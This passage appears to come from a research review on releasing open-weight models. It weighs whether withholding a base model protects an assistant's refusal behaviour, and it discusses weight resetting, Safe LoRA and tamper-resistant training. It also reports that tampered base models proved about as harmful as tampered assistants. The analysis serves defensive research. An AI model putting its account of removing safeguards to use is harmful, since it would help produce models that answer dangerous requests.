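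Publishing an assistant without its base model would do little to protect refusal, because fine-tuning attacks need only the assistant. Comparing the two models does help researchers locate refusal, and anyone who has both can reset selected weights to their base values, as Arora and colleagues did. But withholding the base would also make defensive work harder, since Safe LoRA normally uses both models. The base is fairly easy to approximate for this purpose, as Hsu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced it with an assistant they had fine-tuned on a few harmful examples.

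Releasing both the base model and the assistant creates a different problem for tamper-resistant training, because someone who can't remove the assistant's safeguards can start from the base model instead. In Hossain and colleagues' tests at 8 billion parameters, tampered base models were about as harmful as tampered assistants. The tampered assistants were slightly less harmful in the Qwen3 family and slightly more harmful in Llama 3, where post-training seems to have improved the quality of harmful answers. Even a much stronger version of TAR would therefore achieve little if the developer applied it only to the assistant and also released an unprotected base model. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining could in principle protect both models, but it would do so by limiting what they know rather than by making them better at refusing.
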